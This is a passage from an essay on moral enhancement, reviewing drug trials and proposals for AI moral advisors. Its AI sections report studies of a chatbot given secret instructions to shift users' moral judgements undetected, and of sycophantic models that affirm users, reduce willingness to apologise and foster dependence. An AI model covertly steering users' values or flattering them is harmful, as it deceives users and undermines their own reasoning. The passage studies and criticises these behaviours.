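Declerck's team had noticed one possible exception, distrustful men who had not met the other players. Patterns found after the fact are often accidents, but this one held up in a preregistered trial, which Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported in August 2026 in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. The trial included 359 men whose answers to a questionnaire showed little trust in others. When they played anonymously, those given oxytocin showed about 15% more trust. Adding an earlier sample of 219 men raised the estimate to 16.9%. The effect is probably real, but Declerck and Ernst Fehr, the senior author in 2005, were also on this team, so an independent replication would help.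 Fehr told the University of Zurich (2026) that oxytocin might make people expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less. Nobody yet knows which explanation is right, or whether the result holds for women.

Trust is relevant to the problem of the commons, but more trust is an improvement only when other people deserve it. Playing a game with a stranger for small stakes is also very different from agreeing to cut emissions.

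Oxytocin may also strengthen the loyalties that Persson and Savulescu want to weaken. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* describes a trial in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and could lie about their success to earn money for their group. Those on oxytocin lied more. Ahlskog (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, cites evidence that the hormone increases cooperation within a group and spite towards outsiders, though he adds "if these effects are real".

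Other findings suggest that the effect depends on the person. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* found that oxytocin increased guilt and shame over deliberate harm, most of all in people with little empathy, the group citalopram had not affected. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes research in which a dose made men who had suffered more in childhood more generous and made others less generous. If that holds up, giving everyone oxytocin would make some people morally worse.

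### Propranolol and racial bias

Propranolol is a heart drug that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal and fear. In *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias* (2012), Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave 36 white volunteers a single 40-milligram dose or a placebo. They measured implicit bias with a test of how quickly people pair black and white faces with good and bad words. The drug eliminated the average bias on this test, but it did not change what people said about other races on a questionnaire.

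In *β-Adrenoceptor blockade modulates fusiform gyrus activity* (2015), Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, including Savulescu, repeated the treatment with 40 volunteers and scanned their brains. Again, implicit bias fell and explicit prejudice stayed the same. A brain region involved in recognising faces also became less active when volunteers saw black faces.

Both samples were small, and both studies came from the same group. The psychologist Chris Chambers urged "extreme caution" about the first result in comments to the Science Media Centre, because the drug might have affected automatic responses in general or worked merely by slowing the heart. A reaction-time test is also a poor guide to how a person will treat others. Propranolol might one day help a biased judge give fairer sentences, but nobody has tested this.

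### Psychedelics and self-interest

Philosophers have recently taken more interest in psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of some mushrooms. In *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), again including Savulescu, set out a plan to review the arguments for and against adults taking psychedelics voluntarily for moral improvement. They take up the philosopher Brian Earp's suggestion that a moral enhancer should help people respond well across many situations, not simply turn one emotion up or down. Psychedelics temporarily disrupt the brain's usual patterns of connection, which may help some users break harmful habits of thought. They may also make users more suggestible, and so more vulnerable to unscrupulous therapists and charismatic leaders.

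The evidence that psychedelics improve anyone morally is suggestive at best. Ahlskog cites clinical studies in which people who took psilocybin under careful supervision became more altruistic and less judgemental, with changes still present fourteen months later. LSD made people share more in a laboratory task. But most people can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so a placebo is a weak control, and those who volunteer may well hope to be transformed. Ahlskog also cites a lower rate of reoffending among convicted offenders who use psychedelics, but they may differ from other offenders in many ways.

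Ahlskog's theory of why psychedelics might work is more interesting than the data. He treats moral behaviour as dividing limited money or time between oneself, family and friends, and everyone else. In a simple version of his model, each group's share is proportional to how much a person cares about it. Someone who gives the groups weights of 65, 25 and 10 will divide £100 into £65, £25 and £10. If a drug doubles her concern for family and friends, the division becomes £52, £40 and £8. Strangers now get less, although she cares about them as much as before. If the drug instead halves her self-interest, the division is about £48, £37 and £15, so both other groups gain. Ahlskog therefore prefers treatments that reduce self-interest, and thinks psychedelics may do this by weakening the sense of self.

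This fits the problem of the indifferent majority well, as Ahlskog intends. He says it does not apply to psychopaths, because removing self-interest helps only if a person already has some concern for others. He also says that people who might use weapons of mass destruction need some other intervention. No experiment described here tested a drug on such people. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of 85 articles, concluded that many authors overestimate what is feasible and urged them to turn from enhancing all of humanity to treating specific moral pathologies.

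### Better reasoning or stronger motives?

Harris doubts that drugs of this kind target the source of prejudice. He argues that prejudice, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs about other groups or on reckless generalisation. He thinks the obvious remedy is education, perhaps with help from cognitive enhancement. He would accept a drug that reduced xenophobia by improving general reasoning, but he distrusts one that acts directly on the emotion.

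Douglas answers in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that a treatment doesn't have to address the cause of a problem. Painkillers relieve pain without healing the injury, and gradual exposure can cure a fear of spiders in someone who still thinks they are poisonous. He also cites evidence that implicit racial bias is uncorrelated with belief in racial stereotypes. He imagines a judge, James, whose racist upbringing still inclines him to sentence black defendants more harshly. James knows this and wants to stop. He would learn nothing new from another lecture on racial equality, but a drug that weakened the emotion behind his bias might help.

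Persson and Savulescu see weakness of will as a failure of motivation that knowledge does not cure. They add that hostility can survive beneath outwardly enlightened opinions and break out when resources run short, and cite Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as examples. They also say that no form of cognitive enhancement prevents offences by paedophiles as effectively as drugs that lower their sex drive. This is their most practical example, though the drugs work by removing a temptation and do not make anyone more altruistic.

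Persson and Savulescu are right that knowledge is often not enough. But strengthening a person's motive to do what she believes is right is an improvement only if her beliefs are sound. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, notes that terrorists may be devoted to what they see as their duty, and may even be altruistic towards their own side. If such a person is weak-willed, everyone else is safer. In 2016 Persson and Savulescu accepted part of this objection, arguing that effective moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and the remedy depends on whether the problem is a bias, as with James, or unsound beliefs, as with a sincere fanatic.

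Harris also worries that a drug would remove good responses along with bad ones. A strong aversion to someone who has tortured a person we love is part of caring about that person, and he doubts that any drug could remove aversion to a racial group without removing this aversion too. Some experimental evidence supports the concern. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* notes that negative emotion generally inhibits people from harming others, and reports that lorazepam, a sedative that reduces negative emotion, affected people's choices about harm more than their judgements. The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, calling moral worsening the "almost inevitable" result of trying to improve motivation significantly by biomedical means.

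Douglas concedes that emotions need fine-tuning to the person and the situation. Sympathy for victims is useful in a charity worker but can mislead a judge. He also admits that the history is worrying. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado hoped that electrical stimulation of the brain would produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man", and within months other scientists were proposing it to quell civil rights riots. Still, Douglas points out that many medicines are imprecise and do harm in the wrong dose, and doctors use them cautiously instead of giving them up. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a doctor can usually tell when a patient is getting worse, while people may disagree about whether a moral treatment has made someone worse.

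### Better by whose standard?

Sparrow thinks that Persson and Savulescu take this disagreement too lightly. If all that matters is that people behave better, any drug that makes them do so is a moral enhancer, including whisky when it gives someone the courage to do the right thing. On many other accounts of morality, a good person acts for the right reasons. She helps someone because he needs help, and would not feel the same urge if he didn't. A drug that spread warm feelings regardless of need would not make someone good in this sense. Ahlskog cites evidence that ecstasy, for example, increases empathy towards friends but not strangers.

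One response is to enhance people's ability to regulate their emotions rather than the emotions themselves. Kudlek describes a proposal by Earp and colleagues to improve people's capacity to recognise when empathy is appropriate, and to feel or suppress it accordingly. This would meet much of Sparrow's objection. But that capacity amounts to good judgement, which is close to the better reasoning Harris had wanted, and no drug discussed here reliably produces it.

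Disagreement about morality doesn't rule out every treatment. Hardly anyone thinks a judge should give longer sentences to black defendants, so James could take an effective drug without first deciding whether Kant or the utilitarians are right. But the designers of a programme for whole populations would have to decide how much altruism to trade for how much justice, and the citalopram experiment suggests that such trade-offs exist. Sparrow argues that a state running such a programme would be imposing a contested moral ideal on people who reject it, even if a majority had voted for the programme.

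### Who would run the programme?

Even if people agreed on the aim, they would seem unfit to handle moral bioenhancement if they are too morally deficient to handle their technology. Sparrow calls this a "bootstrapping" problem, and Andersson presents it as a dilemma. Policies written before the treatment would reflect the moral defects of the people who wrote them, but treating people first would require an institution with unenhanced staff. Persson and Savulescu could reply that people are good enough to run the programme, but that would weaken their reason for wanting it.

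In the comments on Andersson's post, Owen Schaefer objected that the argument would also rule out moral education, since parents and teachers have faults too. He added that people might usually judge well but occasionally fail catastrophically, in which case they could use their usually reliable judgement to design a remedy. This seems right, and it removes the paradox, because James can see that he should take the drug even though he is biased. Andersson falls back on the claim that drugs are riskier than education, which is plausible, especially since a pupil can stop listening.

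Sparrow's political worries are harder to answer. If scientists claimed to measure moral improvement, someone would soon propose giving enhanced people more votes. Rulers who believe in their own virtue would welcome a test that confirmed it. Because people disagree about what virtue is, a fraudulent test would be hard to expose.

People may not want the treatment. Douglas cites a survey about enhancing nineteen traits, in which people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. This is a problem for Persson and Savulescu's hopes about climate change. Much of the benefit of one person's greater altruism goes to others, so taking the drug is itself a kind of self-restraint for the common good. Voters who refuse to pay more for fuel may also refuse a drug that would make them willing to. Another commenter on Andersson's post suggested that employers could supply the missing incentive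 by preferring enhanced police officers, teachers and bankers. But as someone replied, an employer who asks for morality may mean loyalty, and a loyal employee is not always good for everyone else.

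## Does AI offer a better route to moral enhancement?

Many people who might refuse a drug to make them kinder already ask computers for advice. Savulescu began to explore AI as a means of moral improvement while he was still defending moral bioenhancement. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) maintain that human moral psychology is too limited for the problems of a globalised world, but they propose using AI instead of altering the brain. The AI would monitor conditions that affect a person's decisions, such as lack of sleep, alert the person to biases, and recommend what to do according to the person's own values.

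Savulescu and Maslen think this approach has an advantage over some biomedical methods because the AI can serve people who disagree about ethics, whereas a drug that strengthens one motive favours one view of what moral improvement is. They also expect the AI to increase autonomy by helping people live by their own standards.

### Advice from the user's own values

Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes their account of how the advice would work. The user sees a list of values, such as fairness, legality, family and environmental protection, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The AI then scores each possible action on each value, from −1 (fully compromises the value) to 1 (fully upholds it), and adjusts the scores by the user's weights.

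Suppose Anna has to get to her cousin's wedding abroad. If she flies, she will be there for the whole weekend. Taking the train would pollute much less, but she would miss the family dinner the night before. On the simplest reading of the method, the AI multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The table shows this calculation with invented scores, a weight of 1 for family, and two alternative weights for the environment.

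| Option | Family score | Environment score | Total if environment has weight 0.5 | Total if environment has weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 1 | −0.8 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Take the train | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

With the higher weight the AI recommends the train, and with the lower weight it recommends the plane.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) connect this idea to the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, which explained moral statements in terms of how an "ideal observer" would react. This observer would know every non-ethical fact, be able to picture all the facts at once, and be impartial, dispassionate and consistent. No human is like that, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, their artificial moral advisor would start from the user's principles, so its advice would always have the form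 "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It could tell someone who cares about animals which eggs to buy, or someone who cares about waste which bin will get a cup recycled. People who cannot state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, or choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts.

Giubilini and Savulescu offer the advisor partly as a challenge to people who object to biomedical means as such, since those people do not usually object to computers. They do not say that the advisor is preferable to moral bioenhancement.

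### Deciding, advising or questioning

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) distinguish three types of proposal by how much they leave to the user. In what they call exhaustive enhancement, the machine decides what people should do, and an implant or the threat of penalties makes them comply. Such a system might book Anna's train ticket and block any attempt to buy a flight. The God Machine comes close to this, but it intervenes only to prevent grave wrongs.

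Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which moral theory to build into such a system, and that its designers may make mistakes. The system could also halt moral progress. Designers in the nineteenth century would probably have built in their own views on slavery and the role of women, and nobody would have been free to act on better ones. People who merely obey would also lose their skill at moral reasoning and the habit of taking responsibility for what they do.

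Lara and Deckers also argued in 2019 that a computer could not make moral decisions. They imagined Geoff, who is about to boil some unfamiliar animals that look like mussels when one of them says "cook me". Geoff might be moved to change his mind, but they thought a computer could only apply criteria that someone had specified in advance, and had no more moral sensitivity than a deckchair. Software is no longer limited to applying such criteria. Language models can discuss unfamiliar cases in ordinary language and bring up considerations that nobody listed in advance, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an advisor that combines several such models. An advisor might be useful even if it cannot feel anything for Geoff's animals.

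Savulescu and his co-authors propose AI of the auxiliary type, which recommends an action and leaves the choice to the user. Anna would learn that the train suits her values better, but she could still fly. Lara and Deckers think this leaves her too passive. She need not understand how the recommendation follows from her values, so if the software stopped working she might decide no better than before. The software also doesn't encourage her to ask whether 0.5 was the right weight for the environment.

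This last complaint is a little unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu, who expect surprising advice to make people think again. A utilitarian whose AI advisor recommends giving away half her income may decide to give more than she does now, or that utilitarianism is too demanding. But Savulescu and Maslen had conceded that users might defer to the machine instead of reflecting more deeply.

Lara and Deckers prefer a Socratic assistant, which questions the user's reasoning and gives no verdict. If Anna said that one passenger makes no difference to the climate, it might ask whether she would accept that argument from everyone else on the plane. It could correct her estimate of the emissions, ask what she thinks she owes her cousin, or warn her that she is too tired to decide well. Once she had decided, it could help her find a train or flight.

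They want the assistant to have no bias towards any ethical theory, but it is hard to see how its questions could be neutral. Questions about emissions would steer Anna away from flying, while questions about her cousin's feelings would steer her towards it. They also suggest that the assistant could point out when a user's view departs from common opinion, but in a society that cares little about the climate, this would give Anna a reason to fly.

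### Freedom, disagreement and safety

Neither an auxiliary advisor nor a Socratic assistant takes away Harris's freedom to fall, because the user can ignore both. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, is more concerned with autonomy as self-determination, which means examining one's values and having the self-control to act on them. On this view, drugs that alter moral emotions can threaten autonomy even when people consent to them, because the recipient is passive during the change. A person in a conversation can consider each proposed change and reject it. Lara admits that a precise enough drug might increase autonomy, for example by helping selfish people see others more clearly. But Lara doubts that one will be available soon, and the drug trials so far support that doubt.

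AI can bypass reasoning too. Lara warns that a system that learns from people's past behaviour could steer them by continually rearranging their choices, in ways they would find hard to detect. Sparrow's point that freedom depends on who has power over whom applies here as well. A company or government that controlled a popular advisor could change its advice without telling anyone. Users would still have the right to ignore the advice, but that offers little protection if they don't know that someone has tampered with it.

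*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that this could work. The researchers asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, then had them discuss some of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. The ratings moved in the intended direction and were still different two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot as convincing as a neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed its purpose. The study was small. The chatbot also pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, which is how extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, although the researchers report ruling this explanation out.

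The auxiliary advisor seems to handle disagreement about values better than a state programme of moral drugs, because no official has to decide how much altruism to trade for how much justice. But it avoids the problem by accepting whatever values the user brings. Klincewicz imagines a racist man who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person. The man gives fairness the highest possible weight, and the AI advises him to report the officer, but he tells himself that fairness doesn't apply to this victim and does nothing. Klincewicz would rather have an AI that argues with the man on the basis of Kantian or utilitarian theory, and hopes to take advantage of the excessive trust people sometimes place in machines.

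Giubilini and Savulescu suggest "moral filters" that would stop the advisor from ever recommending, for example, killing or stealing. Few people would object to such filters, but they would not catch the indifference that worries Persson and Savulescu, which is legal and common. Savulescu and Maslen's own example of a user gives environmental protection a weight of 0. If the advisor follows that weighting, it will do little about climate change. Overriding it would mean taking a side in the dispute the advisor was meant to avoid.

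AI advice has no chemical side effects, does not blunt useful emotions along with harmful ones, and is easy to stop taking. Its dangers are dependence and loss of skill. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing about spending, dating or their careers. They often adopted the AI's verdicts as their own standards without doing any moral reasoning themselves. Lara and Deckers feared this passivity, which the study describes in users of ordinary chatbots.

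### Can advice overcome weakness of will?

Giubilini and Savulescu divide moral failings into three kinds. People lack information or fail to use it, their biases distort their judgement, and weakness of will or their physical state stops them from doing what they judge best. An AI advisor is well suited to addressing the first two. Someone who buys the wrong eggs because she can't interpret the label needs a better source of information, not a stronger motive. But Persson and Savulescu's main complaint was that people already know enough about what is good and are not moved enough by it.

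Lara and Deckers accept that AI "cannot correct the motivational factors" directly, but argue that it may do so indirectly, because good arguments can change what people value and, in time, what they feel. Virtual reality could let users experience something of the lives of distant people their choices affect. Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust a reliable machine more than another person, and to be more attached to decisions they reach themselves.

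This is a reasonable answer for people who have never thought hard about the victims of their choices. Virtual reality looks especially promising for them, since it would have much the same effect as the imaginary drug that made the Oxford professor notice the beggar. The answer is less convincing for weakness of will, because a better argument against flying may not help someone who already accepts the argument but flies anyway.

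AI advice may not owe its influence to good arguments, either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people's judgements even when it came without an argument. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice with a bad justification. Perhaps a bad argument puts people off more than no argument does.

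An AI might still help in more modest ways. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that a sensor could detect low blood sugar, which one study linked to aggression between spouses, and advise the wearer to postpone a difficult conversation. An assistant could also offer to book Anna's train as soon as she decides on it, before she has time to waver. Such help would reduce the willpower that good conduct requires, though it wouldn't make anyone more altruistic.

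Savulescu and Maslen's design could make matters worse because, according to Klincewicz, the system would adjust a user's weights to match her behaviour. If Anna kept flying out of weakness of will after the system had advised her to take the train, it would lower the weight she gives to the environment, even though she hadn't changed her mind about its importance. Once that weight fell to 0.2, the system would start recommending the plane.

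People do seem to act on some kinds of AI advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the language model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had talked about their hobbies. These figures are self-reported, and the advice was mostly meant to benefit the person who received it, whereas following moral advice often involves a sacrifice.

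### Killers, voters and consumers

A would-be mass killer has no reason to consult a moral advisor and could ignore its advice. Giubilini and Savulescu more or less concede this when they say that the advisor would not improve people who lack a basic commitment to being moral. A filter might stop the advisor from helping with an attack, but it would not change the attacker's intention. The advisor's arguments might occasionally dissuade someone who was undecided, but the 2008 article's argument requires a method that works on almost everyone. Only a compulsory exhaustive system would reach determined attackers, and it would face all the objections to the God Machine.

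Ordinary voters and consumers are a better prospect. They already use AI for other reasons, so they don't need to want to become kinder to start using it. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of language model users regularly ask for personal advice. AI can therefore reach people more easily than a drug could, though this only helps if the advice improves what they do.

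Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested this with real money. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the human advisors. The average pledge was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, even though people rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors.

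When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested a sum in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. It affirmed what the user was doing or planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and it did not make users measurably more generous. These results are roughly what one would expect of an advisor that adapts to its users' values. A Socratic assistant might do better, since nobody had told this model to challenge people.

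*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that language models made more effective donation appeals than people did. But a fundraiser has already decided what the listener should do, which Savulescu and Maslen wanted their AI to avoid.

Flattery can also make people behave worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment measured intentions, not whether anyone later apologised. Two other experiments with hypothetical conflicts gave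 similar results. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. A company that offered a Socratic assistant might therefore lose customers to one that offered reassurance.

Even without flattery, a widely used advisor could make people's moral views more alike. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from the best overall consequences. Their judgements shifted towards the model's principles, and most of the shift remained when they judged the dilemmas alone again two weeks later. Some may simply have remembered their earlier answers, but in a second experiment the conversations also affected how people evaluated public policies.

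That matters for the jury theorem, which assumes that voters judge independently. If everyone followed the same advisor and it was right 80% of the time, the majority would also be right 80% of the time. A large electorate of independent voters can do better than that, but an electorate with the shared bias that Savulescu and Persson describe would do far worse. An advisor could therefore help a biased electorate, as long as it did not learn the same bias from its users.
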